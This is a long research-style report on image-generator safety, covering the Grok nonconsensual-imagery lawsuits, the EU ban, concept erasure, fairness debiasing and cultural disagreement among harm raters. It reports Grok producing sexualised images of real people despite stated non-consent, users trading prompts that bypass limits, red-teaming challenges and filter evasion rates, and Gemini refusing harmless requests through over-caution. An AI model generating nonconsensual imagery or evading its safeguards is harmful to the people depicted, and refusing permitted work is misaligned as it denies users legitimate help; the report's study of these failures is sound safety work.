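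In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI first responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that this did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable" (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Requiring payment may discourage casual misuse and make users easier to identify, but it doesn't change which images the model will generate.

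In the middle of the month, xAI announced that it had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". The same request could therefore succeed in one country and fail in another. If the limit depends on the user's location, it also fails to protect people in countries that ban such pictures, because someone elsewhere can still make them and post them on a network available in both countries.

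American officials were not satisfied. California ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to explain what it was doing. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), 35 attorneys general demanded on 23 January that xAI stop Grok from generating nonconsensual sexual images and remove those that remained. They acknowledged that other AI services had similar problems but argued that Grok deserved special attention, partly because xAI had deliberately developed its models to include explicit content (Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*).

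When Reuters tested Grok after the new limits, 45 of 55 prompts (82%) produced sexualised images in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) did in the second. The drop may be due to chance, because with so few prompts the 95% Wilson intervals overlap (70% to 90% and 53% to 80%). Reuters also found in early February that Grok kept producing such images even when users explicitly warned that the people in them did not consent.

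SpaceX acquired xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's images. More than a dozen lawsuits by individuals were already under way, according to The Straits Times. In Britain, member of Parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of herself. The company argues in her case that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy. If a court accepts that argument, privacy law would offer little protection against humiliating images that are obviously fake.

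### Defeated safeguards and missing ones

The states and the company disagree mainly about what kind of failure this was. The company says people who wanted to abuse Grok got around its protections. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the company says it promptly tightened them once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The company also says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued users it accuses of making illegal images.

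Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI stripped out industry-standard safeguards and marketed a mode designed to produce nudity, to win users for a product that was behind its competitors. According to the lawsuit, the system prompt instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that a person is underage. If these quotations are accurate and complete, Grok was instructed to settle doubts about age in the user's favour, which is the opposite of what a cautious filter would do.

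No court has ruled on these allegations, but the public evidence supports part of each account. The spicy mode was an advertised feature, so users didn't have to defeat a safeguard to get sexual pictures from it. But Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded prompts that got round the limits Grok did have, and that the company was slow to respond. The lawsuit also alleges that the standalone Grok app and website still produced nonconsensual images after X announced its changes in January. If so, those products lacked the safeguard, however well it worked on X.

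In Reuters' tests, plain requests succeeded most of the time, even though the company behind the service had announced limits. These results are harder to classify because the limits may have worked poorly or may not have applied in the places the reporters sent their prompts from.

The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. Adversarial training can strengthen a model's resistance to requests that its developer wants it to refuse. It would have done nothing about a mode that the developer built to accept them. The difference also shows up in the numbers. White Circle's optimised prompts rarely obtained explicit pictures from GPT-Image-2, while Reuters obtained sexualised pictures from Grok in most of its attempts. (The two tests counted different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.)

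Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, and asks for $2,500 for each wilful violation. A company that makes no promises about safety can't be accused of breaking them, so a law against misleading consumers gives developers a reason to be careful about what they announce as well as what their models draw. Both states also accuse the company of failing to provide adequate safeguards, which is closer to what European law now addresses directly.

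### What the European ban requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two kinds of AI system to the AI Act's prohibited practices. The first generates or manipulates realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second generates child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a "without right" defence. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the ban starts on 2 December 2026 and applies to providers of general-purpose generators as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

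A developer breaks the rule by putting a system on the market whose intended purpose is to produce such material, whatever safeguards it has. A developer also breaks the rule by putting a general-purpose generator on the market without reasonable and adequate safeguards, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification of the system. The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the developer observes or learns about from others.

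So the law does not require that a model never produce a forbidden picture. A single result that nobody can repeat would probably not count as reproducible. A prompt that works one time in 20 is harder to judge, since anyone who tries it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting the picture at least once.

The regulation's preamble lists measures that a developer could use, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks, output filters and systems for detecting abuse. It does not name adversarial training or make any single measure compulsory. But under the preamble, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. A developer whose only safeguard was refusal training on the plain names of forbidden concepts would have trouble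 meeting that standard, because researchers have published attacks on this weakness for years.

The word "demonstrably" also makes measurement a legal matter. The preamble sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't say who should judge the images. White Circle's comparison of judges showed how much results can vary with the judge. A regulator would need to specify the test before it could compare two developers' results.

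For published models, what developers have to consider depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Typing an adversarial prompt modifies nothing, so developers have to consider it. Training a model further on new pictures changes its weights, but ready-made software has made this easy, and Suriyakumar and colleagues showed that even harmless further training can bring erased content back. Deleting a filter from published code takes even less effort. The article sets no threshold for any of these cases. A strict reading would favour resistance trained into the weights, which users can't simply delete.

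Correcting misuse is also harder once the weights are public. The developer can release a better version but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix it for every user at once. The preamble allows for this. It calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it names open-source releases as an example.

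The model can't check consent, so according to the preamble, systems intended to make intimate images of real people should come with a way to collect and demonstrate it. People and businesses that use a generator break the rule only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material, so generating a nude by accident is not an offence under this article.

The ban covers less than the public argument about Grok did. It does not apply to partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts are covered and nothing sexually explicit happens, so it probably excludes many pictures of adults edited into underwear or swimwear. xAI's own limits in January, by contrast, were about revealing clothing. The ban also excludes cartoonish pictures of adults and nudes of people who can't be identified, so White Circle's success rates for nudity don't directly measure breaches of the law. Violent and hateful pictures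 are outside the ban as well, and other laws and developers' own rules set the standard for those.

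## Can discriminatory images be trained away?

Adversarial training needs a target concept. Methods such as AdvUnlearn search for adversarial prompts around the concept's name, and a judge then checks individual pictures for it. This suits nudity, which a classifier can usually recognise in one picture. Discrimination is harder because it takes several forms. A hateful symbol is visible in one image. Other images demean a group by combining elements that are harmless separately. A stereotype, such as a model drawing nearly every doctor as a man, shows up only across many images.

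### Hateful symbols and scenes

A hate symbol has a name and a recognisable shape, so a developer can try to erase it from an image model the same way they would erase a church or an artist's style. If the erasure works, the model also can't draw the symbol for a history book.

Published tests of adversarial training on hateful images are hard to find. Yin and colleagues tested S-GRACE on nudity, violence and illegal activity. Farashah and colleagues ran TEA on all the I2P prompts, which span seven categories of harm, but counted only exposed body parts. TEA left just eight of those, but that count doesn't measure hateful content. A broad comparison of erasure methods, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), covers nudity, violence and horror.

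The best evidence on hate comes from a test of a steering method. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares its own steering method, EBSG, with several others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 60 I2P prompts per category. A vision-language model sorted the pictures into safe, partly harmful, fully harmful and irrelevant. The table gives the share it judged safe or partly harmful, so higher is better.

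| Method | Sexual | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| UCE | 60.0% | 23.3% | 25.0% |
| RECE | 61.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 86.7% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| SAFREE | 83.3% | 28.3% | 43.3% |
| EBSG | 98.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |

UCE and RECE, the two methods here that change the model's weights, barely reduced hateful content. EBSG did much better, but 16.7% of its pictures for the hate prompts were still fully harmful. Another 16.7% were irrelevant, meaning the method had destroyed their content.

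EBSG divides a broad category into narrower ones. For hate, these include hate symbols, dehumanising memes and grotesque depictions. It gives each one a harmless substitute and changes the noise prediction only where that kind of content is forming:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\tilde\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\,(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}})$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon$ is the ordinary guided prediction, $f$ runs over the narrower categories, $M_f$ marks the affected regions of the picture, and $s$ sets the strength. Each $d$ is the difference between the prediction for a description and the unprompted prediction. When Kil and colleagues averaged the narrower categories into one direction, the result for hate fell from 66.7% to 58.3%, while that for sexual content stayed at 98.3%. The drop is only five pictures, but it fits the idea that "hate" is too varied a category for one direction to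 represent.

The judge was also less reliable here. Its ratings matched people's on 93.0% of the sexual images but only 78.6% of the hateful ones and 70.0% of those showing harassment. People often disagree with each other about hateful images too, and White Circle's raters had a kappa of 0.24.

### Harmless elements that demean together

An image can insult a group by placing its members beside an ordinary object that evokes an old slur. Training a model not to generate the object would prevent the insult, but it would also prevent thousands of harmless pictures.

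Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, built a test from 51 pairs of such elements, 14 of them covering hate speech and discrimination. They used 5,851 prompts that combine the elements and counted a picture as a failure only if it showed both elements and conveyed the harmful meaning.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on 41.5% of the prompts and FLUX.1, a much newer model, on 98.4%. The older model failed less often mostly because it was less capable. It drew both elements only 48.6% of the time, and 85.3% of those pictures were harmful. So for this kind of harm, a model becomes less safe as it gets better at following prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, tested through its public interface, failed on 84% of 510 text prompts.

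These rates may be somewhat too high, because the automatic classifier built for the benchmark may come close to treating any picture that contains both elements as harmful. Three experts checked the collection and agreed well, but they were comparing each picture with an intended meaning, which is easier than judging it without one.

Existing filters did poorly. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught none of the harmful pictures, and Q16, a general detector of unsafe images, caught 52.9%. A prompt filter called NSFW-T caught 83.1%, but it also flagged about 35% of the safe cases, judging by its published precision and accuracy.

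Erasure did little better. The team applied nine mitigation methods to SDXL for the ten pairs with the most prompts. The original model failed on 77% of these prompts. ESD reduced this to 60%, and CoGFD, a method designed for harmful combinations, reduced it to 62%. KSCU had the lowest rate, 55%, but it also lowered the model's success at drawing unrelated pairs from 89% to 71%. Much of ESD's improvement came from pictures that lacked one of the two elements. Among pictures that contained both, 85% were still harmful, compared with 94% before ESD.

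Zhang, Liang and colleagues instead trained filters on the combinations themselves. One detector's recall rose from 21% to 91% on pairs it had trained on, but only to 68% on new pairs. Some of the learning evidently carried over, but new insults keep appearing, and a search around the names of known pairs won't find them.

### A skew that no single picture shows

Suppose a model produces 100 pictures for "a photo of a doctor", and 90 of them show men. A judge that examines them one at a time finds all 100 acceptable. It would give the same verdict if 50 showed men, so its verdicts provide no training signal for correcting the imbalance.

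A stricter judge wouldn't help. Let $s$ be the share of pictures that show men, and suppose the judge gives each of them a penalty $a$ and each picture of a woman a penalty $b$. The average penalty is

$$L=as+b(1-s)$$

If neither picture breaks a rule, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so the loss is zero for every value of $s$. If the developer penalises pictures of men, the loss is linear in $s$ and lowest at $s=0$, where the model draws only women. No choice of $a$ and $b$ makes an even split the only minimum.

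A loss on the share itself does. With

$$L=(s-0.5)^2$$

the loss is 0.16 at a share of 90% and zero at 50%, and it rises again if the model overshoots. To calculate it, training has to look at many pictures together.

### Training on the whole distribution

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a practical method. The model being trained generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group. The program then draws a random set of group labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures in the way that changes the classifier's predictions least. Averaging over many draws gives each picture a target group and a confidence in that target. Training pushes the picture towards its target if the confidence is high enough.

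Take a batch of four pictures that all look male to the classifier, and a target of equal shares:

| Picture | Probability of "man" | Chance that its label is "woman" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 94% | woman |
| B | 0.90 | 69% | woman |
| C | 0.95 | 31% | man |
| D | 0.99 | 6% | man |

Picture A is the easiest to change, so it gets the label "woman" unless all four random labels are "man", a 1-in-16 chance. If training required a confidence of 80%, it would correct A, keep D as it is and ignore the other two. A's label also depends on the rest of the batch, so if the other three pictures clearly showed women, A would get the label "man".

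Other loss terms keep each picture close to what the original model would have produced from the same noise, and keep the faces realistic. Each denoising step feeds into the next, so the exact gradient of the loss grows out of control over the whole sequence. In one test, training with it made no progress in 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues fixed this by ignoring the effects of one step on another.

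The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares of the images, averaged over all pairs of groups. For gender it runs from 0 to 1, and a model whose images show 90% men scores 0.8. With more groups the maximum is lower, because even when every image shows the same group, the pairs of absent groups have a difference of zero, which lowers the average.

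| Model | Gender (maximum 1) | Race (maximum 0.5) | Both combined (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| UCE, applied to both | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Trained on gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Trained on race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained on both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The original model's race score of 0.42 is lower than its gender score but closer to its maximum. Training on both attributes removed most of the skew. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 on gender by chance, so the trained model's 0.16 is a very good result. UCE, the closed-form erasure method, barely helped on the same problem.

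Training on one attribute doesn't fix the others. Balancing race alone left gender slightly more skewed than before, and balancing gender and race together reduced the share of people aged about 40 or over from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a 25% target for that age group raised its share to 24.8%. The correction for race was also weaker on natural prompts that described a style or setting, where the score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

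As with AdvUnlearn, training the text encoder worked better. Training the denoiser as well gave slightly lower bias scores, but it worsened skin texture, and the model learned to draw faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and people would assign to the other. A low score can therefore come from classifier errors, which is why Shen and colleagues used separate classifiers for training and testing. Their groups are also crude, with two genders and four broad racial categories.

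Later methods try to use less compute or make the correction more precise. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) measures skew from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (every picture shows the same group). For CEOs, its method reduced gender skew from 0.88 to 0.01 on basic prompts and from 1.00 to 0.07 on more complex ones. *LightFair* (2025) trains only the text encoder and reports that pictures for general prompts barely change, though it checked this only by visual comparison on 16 prompts.

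Some methods change only the generation process. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) steers pictures of nurses, firefighters and CEOs away from the biased version of the concept. *FairImagen* (2025) uses post-processing to correct gender bias, racial bias or both, with adjustable strength. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) finds clusters among pictures of "a person" and uses them to rebalance pictures of occupations, so nobody has to list the groups. This avoids arguments about categories, but the clusters may not match the groups people care about.

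None of these methods involves an attacker. An adversarial version would search for the prompts on which the shares are furthest from the target and correct the model on those. This would take a lot of computation. If each of AdvUnlearn's 30,000 search steps needed 60 finished pictures to measure a share, one run would require 1.8 million pictures.

### When the language of the prompt changes the picture

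The fairness experiments used English prompts, and balance in English may not carry over to other languages. In *SoS* ("Surface over Semantics"), Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested how strongly a prompt's language affects the picture. They wrote English prompts for a person, woman or man from each of 171 cultures, had native speakers translate them into 13 other languages, and ran them through seven models.

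A Finnish prompt for a picture of a German woman should produce the same kind of picture as an English one. To measure whether it does, they represented each picture as an embedding $e$ and calculated

$$\text{SoS}=\cos(m_{\text{culture}},e)-\cos(m_{\text{language}},e)$$

where $m_{\text{culture}}$ is the average embedding of all pictures meant to show Germans, and $m_{\text{language}}$ is the average for all pictures from Finnish prompts. A negative score means that the picture looks more like the typical result of a Finnish prompt than like the typical picture of a German.

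Six of the seven models had a negative average, and each of those six showed a strong effect in at least two languages. An effect counted as strong if it was in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would qualify however small the effect was. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, but even it followed the language more than the meaning in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not explicitly trained it on. This suggests that the models rely on the look of a language when they haven't learned it well. In two models, the effect also grew in the later layers of the text encoder.

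Trees, often in snowy forests, appeared in more than 68% of the images that one Stable Diffusion model generated from Finnish prompts. Descriptions of the images Kandinsky 2.1 generated from Chinese prompts included the word "blood" 24.7% of the time, although the prompts were only for a picture of a person. FLUX's images from Chinese prompts included 61.9% of the visual stereotypes of Chinese people in an existing list.

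The score is only a rough guide, since it matched the majority view of three annotators on 74% of pictures, and the annotators often disagreed about which culture a picture showed. Holtermann and colleagues think the language of a request may sometimes matter. A request for the president's house could reasonably produce a different building in each language, while a medieval knight should stay the same.

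### Over-correction and the Gemini case

Debiasing can overcorrect a model. According to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), many debiased models struggle to draw the previously dominant group even when the prompt names it. Asked for a male doctor, such a model may draw a woman. A test that uses only neutral prompts would miss this failure because the results would look perfectly balanced.

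The best-known public case of over-correction is Google's Gemini chatbot. In early February 2024, Google let it generate pictures of people using a model called Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google then suspended the feature, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

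Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for something general, such as football players. But the feature also showed a range of people where that was clearly inappropriate, and the model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong" and promised extensive testing before the feature generated people again. White Circle's tests of the Nano Banana models show that Google's image models now do so.

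Raghavan doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the model's weights, its instructions or users' prompts, so the case is weak evidence about any particular training method. The right share of a group in the images depends on the prompt, and Google applied a target meant for "someone walking a dog" to prompts about a particular time and place. Developers could repeat this mistake with distribution-level training if they set the same target for every prompt.

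### Which distribution is right?

Some people think pictures should reflect the real world, so if 30% of doctors are women, 30% of pictures of doctors should show women. The developer would still have to choose a country and a year, and would need statistics for every occupation. This view can also support changing a model. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Stable Diffusion exaggerates the links between gender and occupation in its training data.

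Equal shares are easier to specify, and they address the worry that millions of skewed pictures will reinforce the skew. But what counts as equal depends on the categories used. Shen and colleagues began with categories that included White, Middle Eastern and Latino, but merged these three because their classifiers had trouble telling them apart. The merger changed the definition of fairness. With equal shares for the seven categories they name, those three would together make up 43% of the pictures, and Black people would make up 14%. After the merger, each of these shares is 25%.

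Others would give users what they ask for. Raghavan endorses this for explicit requests, such as a white veterinarian with a dog, and for particular cultural or historical settings. This is the most defensible of the three approaches, because a picture that contradicts the request is wrong whichever distribution one prefers. But it doesn't determine what to show for "a photo of a veterinarian", which names no group, and the stereotypes in the fairness experiments come from prompts like this.

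For those prompts, someone has to choose a default. Shen and colleagues argue that equality isn't always ideal, and they let whoever trains the model set the target. Experiments can then test whether the model reaches the target and still follows explicit requests, but not whether the target was right. Users can't easily notice the choice either, because someone who asks for one picture of a doctor sees one doctor, and only the company can see the distribution across millions of requests.

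## Can harmful content be defined across cultures?

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful in a single picture. In adversarial training, a person or program makes this judgement when naming the concept to erase, when choosing prompts harmless enough for the retain set, and when assessing the finished pictures. For insults, religious offence and stereotypes, the judgement can depend on the viewer.

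A trained model treats the same request from two countries in the same way, because none of its inputs identifies the viewer. If people disagree and training uses all their verdicts, the squared error settles on a compromise. In the running example, the original model predicts 0.8 for a concept and ESD's target is −0.4. Suppose a share $q$ of the training examples calls for erasing the concept and the rest call for keeping it. For a prediction $p$, the loss is

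$$L=q\,(p+0.4)^2+(1-q)\,(p-0.8)^2$$

which is lowest at $p=0.8-1.2q$. With an even split, the model learns to predict 0.2, the same as without a prompt, so it ignores the word. If only a fifth of the examples object, it predicts 0.56. With guidance at 7.5, the result is 2.9, compared with 4.7 for the original model. The minority's objection makes the concept weaker but doesn't remove it.

### The same picture in different places

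*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) contains scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but have a documented offensive meaning somewhere. In one, a man in a green cap poses beside his wife and her colleague. In parts of East Asia, the cap mocks a man whose wife is unfaithful. In another, a smiling tourist holds up two fingers with the back of the hand towards the camera, which is an insult in parts of Europe. A third shows a garlanded cow walking through the gate of a butcher's yard, which causes religious offence in parts of South Asia.

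People in one place can also disagree about what is harmful. Some South American folk saints have a large, law-abiding following, but criminals have also adopted their images. Jang and colleagues used news and legal sources to place some of these images in crime-related categories. They acknowledge that these labels may reproduce a police view of a minority religious practice, and call them provisional. A model trained on such labels could learn to suppress pictures of ordinary devotion.

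*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reports a disagreement about a picture that contains no symbols. Google's Gemini had generated a picture of children using technology in a Congolese village. A participant from South Africa thought it reflected everyday conditions in rural Africa. A participant from the UK objected that the children looked regimented, while a prompt that named no place had produced children in a relaxed, museum-like setting. She compared the village picture to images that aid organisations have long distributed. Both could be right, because a realistic picture can still repeat a demeaning convention.

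### How much do raters disagree?

Researchers at Google measured disagreement on a larger scale with a dataset called DIVE (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Whose View of Safety?*). Its pictures come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public red-teaming challenge. Participants looked for prompts that seem harmless but lead image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E to produce harmful pictures. Five professional raters trained in safety policy then judged each submission. For 44% of the prompt-picture pairs, all five agreed with the submitter that the result was unsafe, and for 34% none did.

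Rastogi and colleagues took 1,000 of these pairs: 450 concerning bias, 300 sexually explicit and 250 violent. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 pairs and rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Each pair received about 32 responses.

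Overall agreement among raters, corrected for chance, was 0.24. To compare groups, the researchers estimated how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher rating than a rater from another, controlling for the other demographic attributes and the picture's topic.

| Who gives the higher rating | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman, compared with a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
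| A Black rater, compared with a White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A rater aged 18–27, compared with one aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A value of 0.5 means no difference. If ties count as half for each rater, 0.57 means that the Black rater's score is higher in 57 of 100 random comparisons and the White rater's in 43. These differences are statistically significant but small, so a person's ethnicity is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular picture.

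The gap between Black and White raters narrows when they consider harm to others. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77 on the first question, a difference of 0.43. On the second, they averaged 1.35 and 1.15, a difference of 0.20. Raters can apparently anticipate some harm that they don't feel themselves. A developer who can't recruit every group could at least ask the second question, though it doesn't close the gap.

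Do members of a group agree with one another? Rastogi and colleagues measured this with the group association index:

$$\text{GAI}=\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

The index was highest for Black raters aged 18–27, at about 1.39 (agreement of 0.326 within the group divided by 0.235 with outsiders). Black raters aged 28–43 followed at 1.29. Only these two groups and Black raters as a whole had results that remained significant after a correction for testing many groups. East Asian and Latinx raters aged 44 or over scored 0.83, so they agreed less with one another than with outsiders. Even among the young Black raters, the most cohesive group, agreement was only 0.33, so a group's average rating combines the views of many people who disagree with one another.

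Small differences can still change a verdict near the cutoff. The researchers simulated ordinary safety reviews by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaging each set, and repeating this 100 times. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs (about 6% of all bias pairs) that the other raters considered safe. Women flagged more pairs than men in all three categories, and they also flagged most of the pairs that men did.

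These counts are less certain than 100 repetitions suggest. Each pair had only about six ratings from any one ethnic group, so every draw of five used nearly the same ratings. If those six people were unusually strict, the pair would be flagged repeatedly. Rerunning the simulation with randomly formed groups would show how many pairs are flagged by chance.

### How the selection affects the results

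Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which the submitter and the five policy raters had disagreed. This makes sense for a study of disagreement, but the figure of 0.24 therefore doesn't measure how much people agree about generated pictures in general.

The study found that the professional policy raters and two automatic classifiers missed many biased pictures that the larger group considered harmful, and it suggests that existing evaluations have blind spots. However, the selection of pairs for DIVE favoured pictures that the policy raters had passed, which gave those raters more chances to be wrong. Their majority had called about 53% of the original collection unsafe, compared with only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. For 366 of the 1,000 pairs, the submitter had been the only one to object. The team also didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so it can't separate the effect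 of their training from that of their backgrounds.

All 637 raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. They came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and had agreed to see harmful content. The ethnic category "East Asian" included people from the Middle East, and "South Asian" included people from Southeast Asia.

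Fifty of the bias pairs concern African nationalities, and some of the prompts describe Nigerian life, such as a Workers' Day celebration, but nobody living in Africa rated them for DIVE. A Black rater in London may notice insults that a White rater misses, but may not know how someone in Lagos would see a picture. DIVE shows that people in two wealthy English-speaking countries disagree a great deal. It is reasonable to expect more disagreement worldwide, but this study can't measure it.

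### What the raters were reacting to

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments that the same raters left on the same pairs, though a third of the raters wrote none. The comments help explain the ratings but are not independent evidence for them.

Some ratings of harm partly reflected image quality. Raters described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a distortion as a sign of pain, but another said such a face wasn't harmful at all. Most people who rated a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint thought it looked violent, and some mentioned blood. Others judged the prompt separately from the picture, calling a prompt racist but the resulting picture harmless.

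Both habits would affect training. A judge trained on these ratings would learn to penalise distorted faces, so a generator could lower its measured harm just by drawing faces better. If raters object to the prompt, changing the image may not satisfy them. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings can't separate the safety of the prompt from that of the image.

Moral views also influenced the ratings. Using GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found moral language in 24.4% of the comments but only 7.0% of the prompts. Comments about care or purity, a moral concern related to disgust, came with higher ratings of harm and lower agreement. Clearer instructions may therefore reduce confusion about a blurred face, but they won't settle disagreements about values.

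Groups of raters do not differ simply because some are reacting to pictures of people like themselves. Many of the sexual pictures showed women, which could explain why women reacted more strongly, and comparing harm to self with harm to others partly tests this. Women rated harm to others 0.22 points higher than harm to themselves, while men rated it 0.36 points higher. This difference between women and men hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 pairs with sexual or gender-related content. The difference between White and other raters also persisted without 200 pairs about race or nationality.

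### Can a model judge for another culture?

Recruiting raters in every country is expensive, so Jang and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology used a language model instead. Their benchmark contains 10,709 prompts whose harmful meaning depends on local knowledge and 2,648 controls whose harm is obvious anywhere. It covers ten kinds of harm in East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America.

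The local meanings come from sources such as hate-symbol catalogues, legal registers and academic books, and each has at least two independent sources. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked every candidate, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.73. They accepted 1,452 local meanings, and a language model turned each into about seven prompts.

The same judging model then scored each prompt seven times. In six of these runs it took the role of a cultural anthropologist from one region and received a paragraph of regional knowledge. In the seventh it received no cultural information. Each judge read a structured description of the scene and rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly it fitted a named kind of harm. The main measure is

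$$\Delta=s_{\text{region}}-s_{\text{blind}}$$

where $s_{\text{region}}$ is the score from the judge for the region concerned and $s_{\text{blind}}$ the score from the judge without cultural information. For the local prompts, the averages were 7.74 and 6.92, a gap of 0.82. For the controls, the gap was −0.02, so the regional judges weren't simply harsher about everything. The gap was smallest for Europe, at 0.55, where many of the symbols are far-right codes known worldwide, and largest for North America, at 1.25.

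The culture-blind judge's instructions named the kind of harm to look for. A real filter wouldn't get this hint and might miss more. A judge without regional knowledge can also be too strict. When Jang and colleagues scored an older set of prompts, the culture-blind judge gave those about legal advice 6.2, while three regional judges gave them between 3.8 and 4.4.

The regional judges' higher scores could come from their knowledge or from the instruction to think like an expert. In one test, the East Asian judge scored local prompts at 7.67 with its own regional knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with knowledge about Europe, which suggests that the content of the knowledge matters. But in a test on 120 prompts, the gap between the regional and culture-blind judges was −0.10 when the instructions told every judge to consider coded and culture-specific meanings and also told the regional judges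 not to inflate their scores. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the first change helping the culture-blind judge and the second holding the regional ones back. So the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, and some of it may come from knowledge that the model has but doesn't use unless told to.

The human checks support the prompts more than they support the judges. Twenty-six native speakers from outside the team reviewed the prompts, and the team kept only those that one of them confirmed as harmful in the region. Five countries had only one reviewer each, and South America's 1,893 prompts depended on one person from Brazil and one from Argentina. Confirming that a prompt is harmful also doesn't establish whether local people would score it closer to 7.74 or 6.92.

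A model playing a role may not be able to replace the people it represents. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate the DIVE pairs from the viewpoint of each demographic group. The rank correlation between its ratings and that group's was about 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the instructions named no group. The demographic details may not have caused this improvement, because the instructions that included them also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, which the basic version did not. Larger models may do better, but a developer would have to check their ratings against people's.

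Jang and colleagues also report that 96.3% of a sample of their local prompts got past the built-in text and image filters of five generators. The controls got past them about 88% of the time, so most of this failure has little to do with culture. Llama Guard 4, a separate moderation model, blocked slightly more of the local prompts (54.4%) than of the controls (50.5%). Its clearest weakness was religious offence, where it blocked only 37.1%.

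The team removed many of the hardest cases from the benchmark, including symbols whose meaning people dispute, and political dissent and satire of leaders, which some governments censor. The benchmark covers no setting in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia or Oceania, and all its prompts are in English. It groups Pakistan with the Middle East on religious grounds, but Bangladesh and Indonesia with South Asia. Each of these choices is defensible, but all of them would affect a model trained on the benchmark.

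### Asking communities directly

Kiden and colleagues held workshops and evaluations with 59 people from 19 countries. They studied how well image generators represent cultures, which overlaps with safety but is distinct from it. They first planned to turn a list of cultural elements, such as clothing, food and festivals, into a benchmark. Participants warned them against a universal test and argued that members of a community should judge images depicting it.

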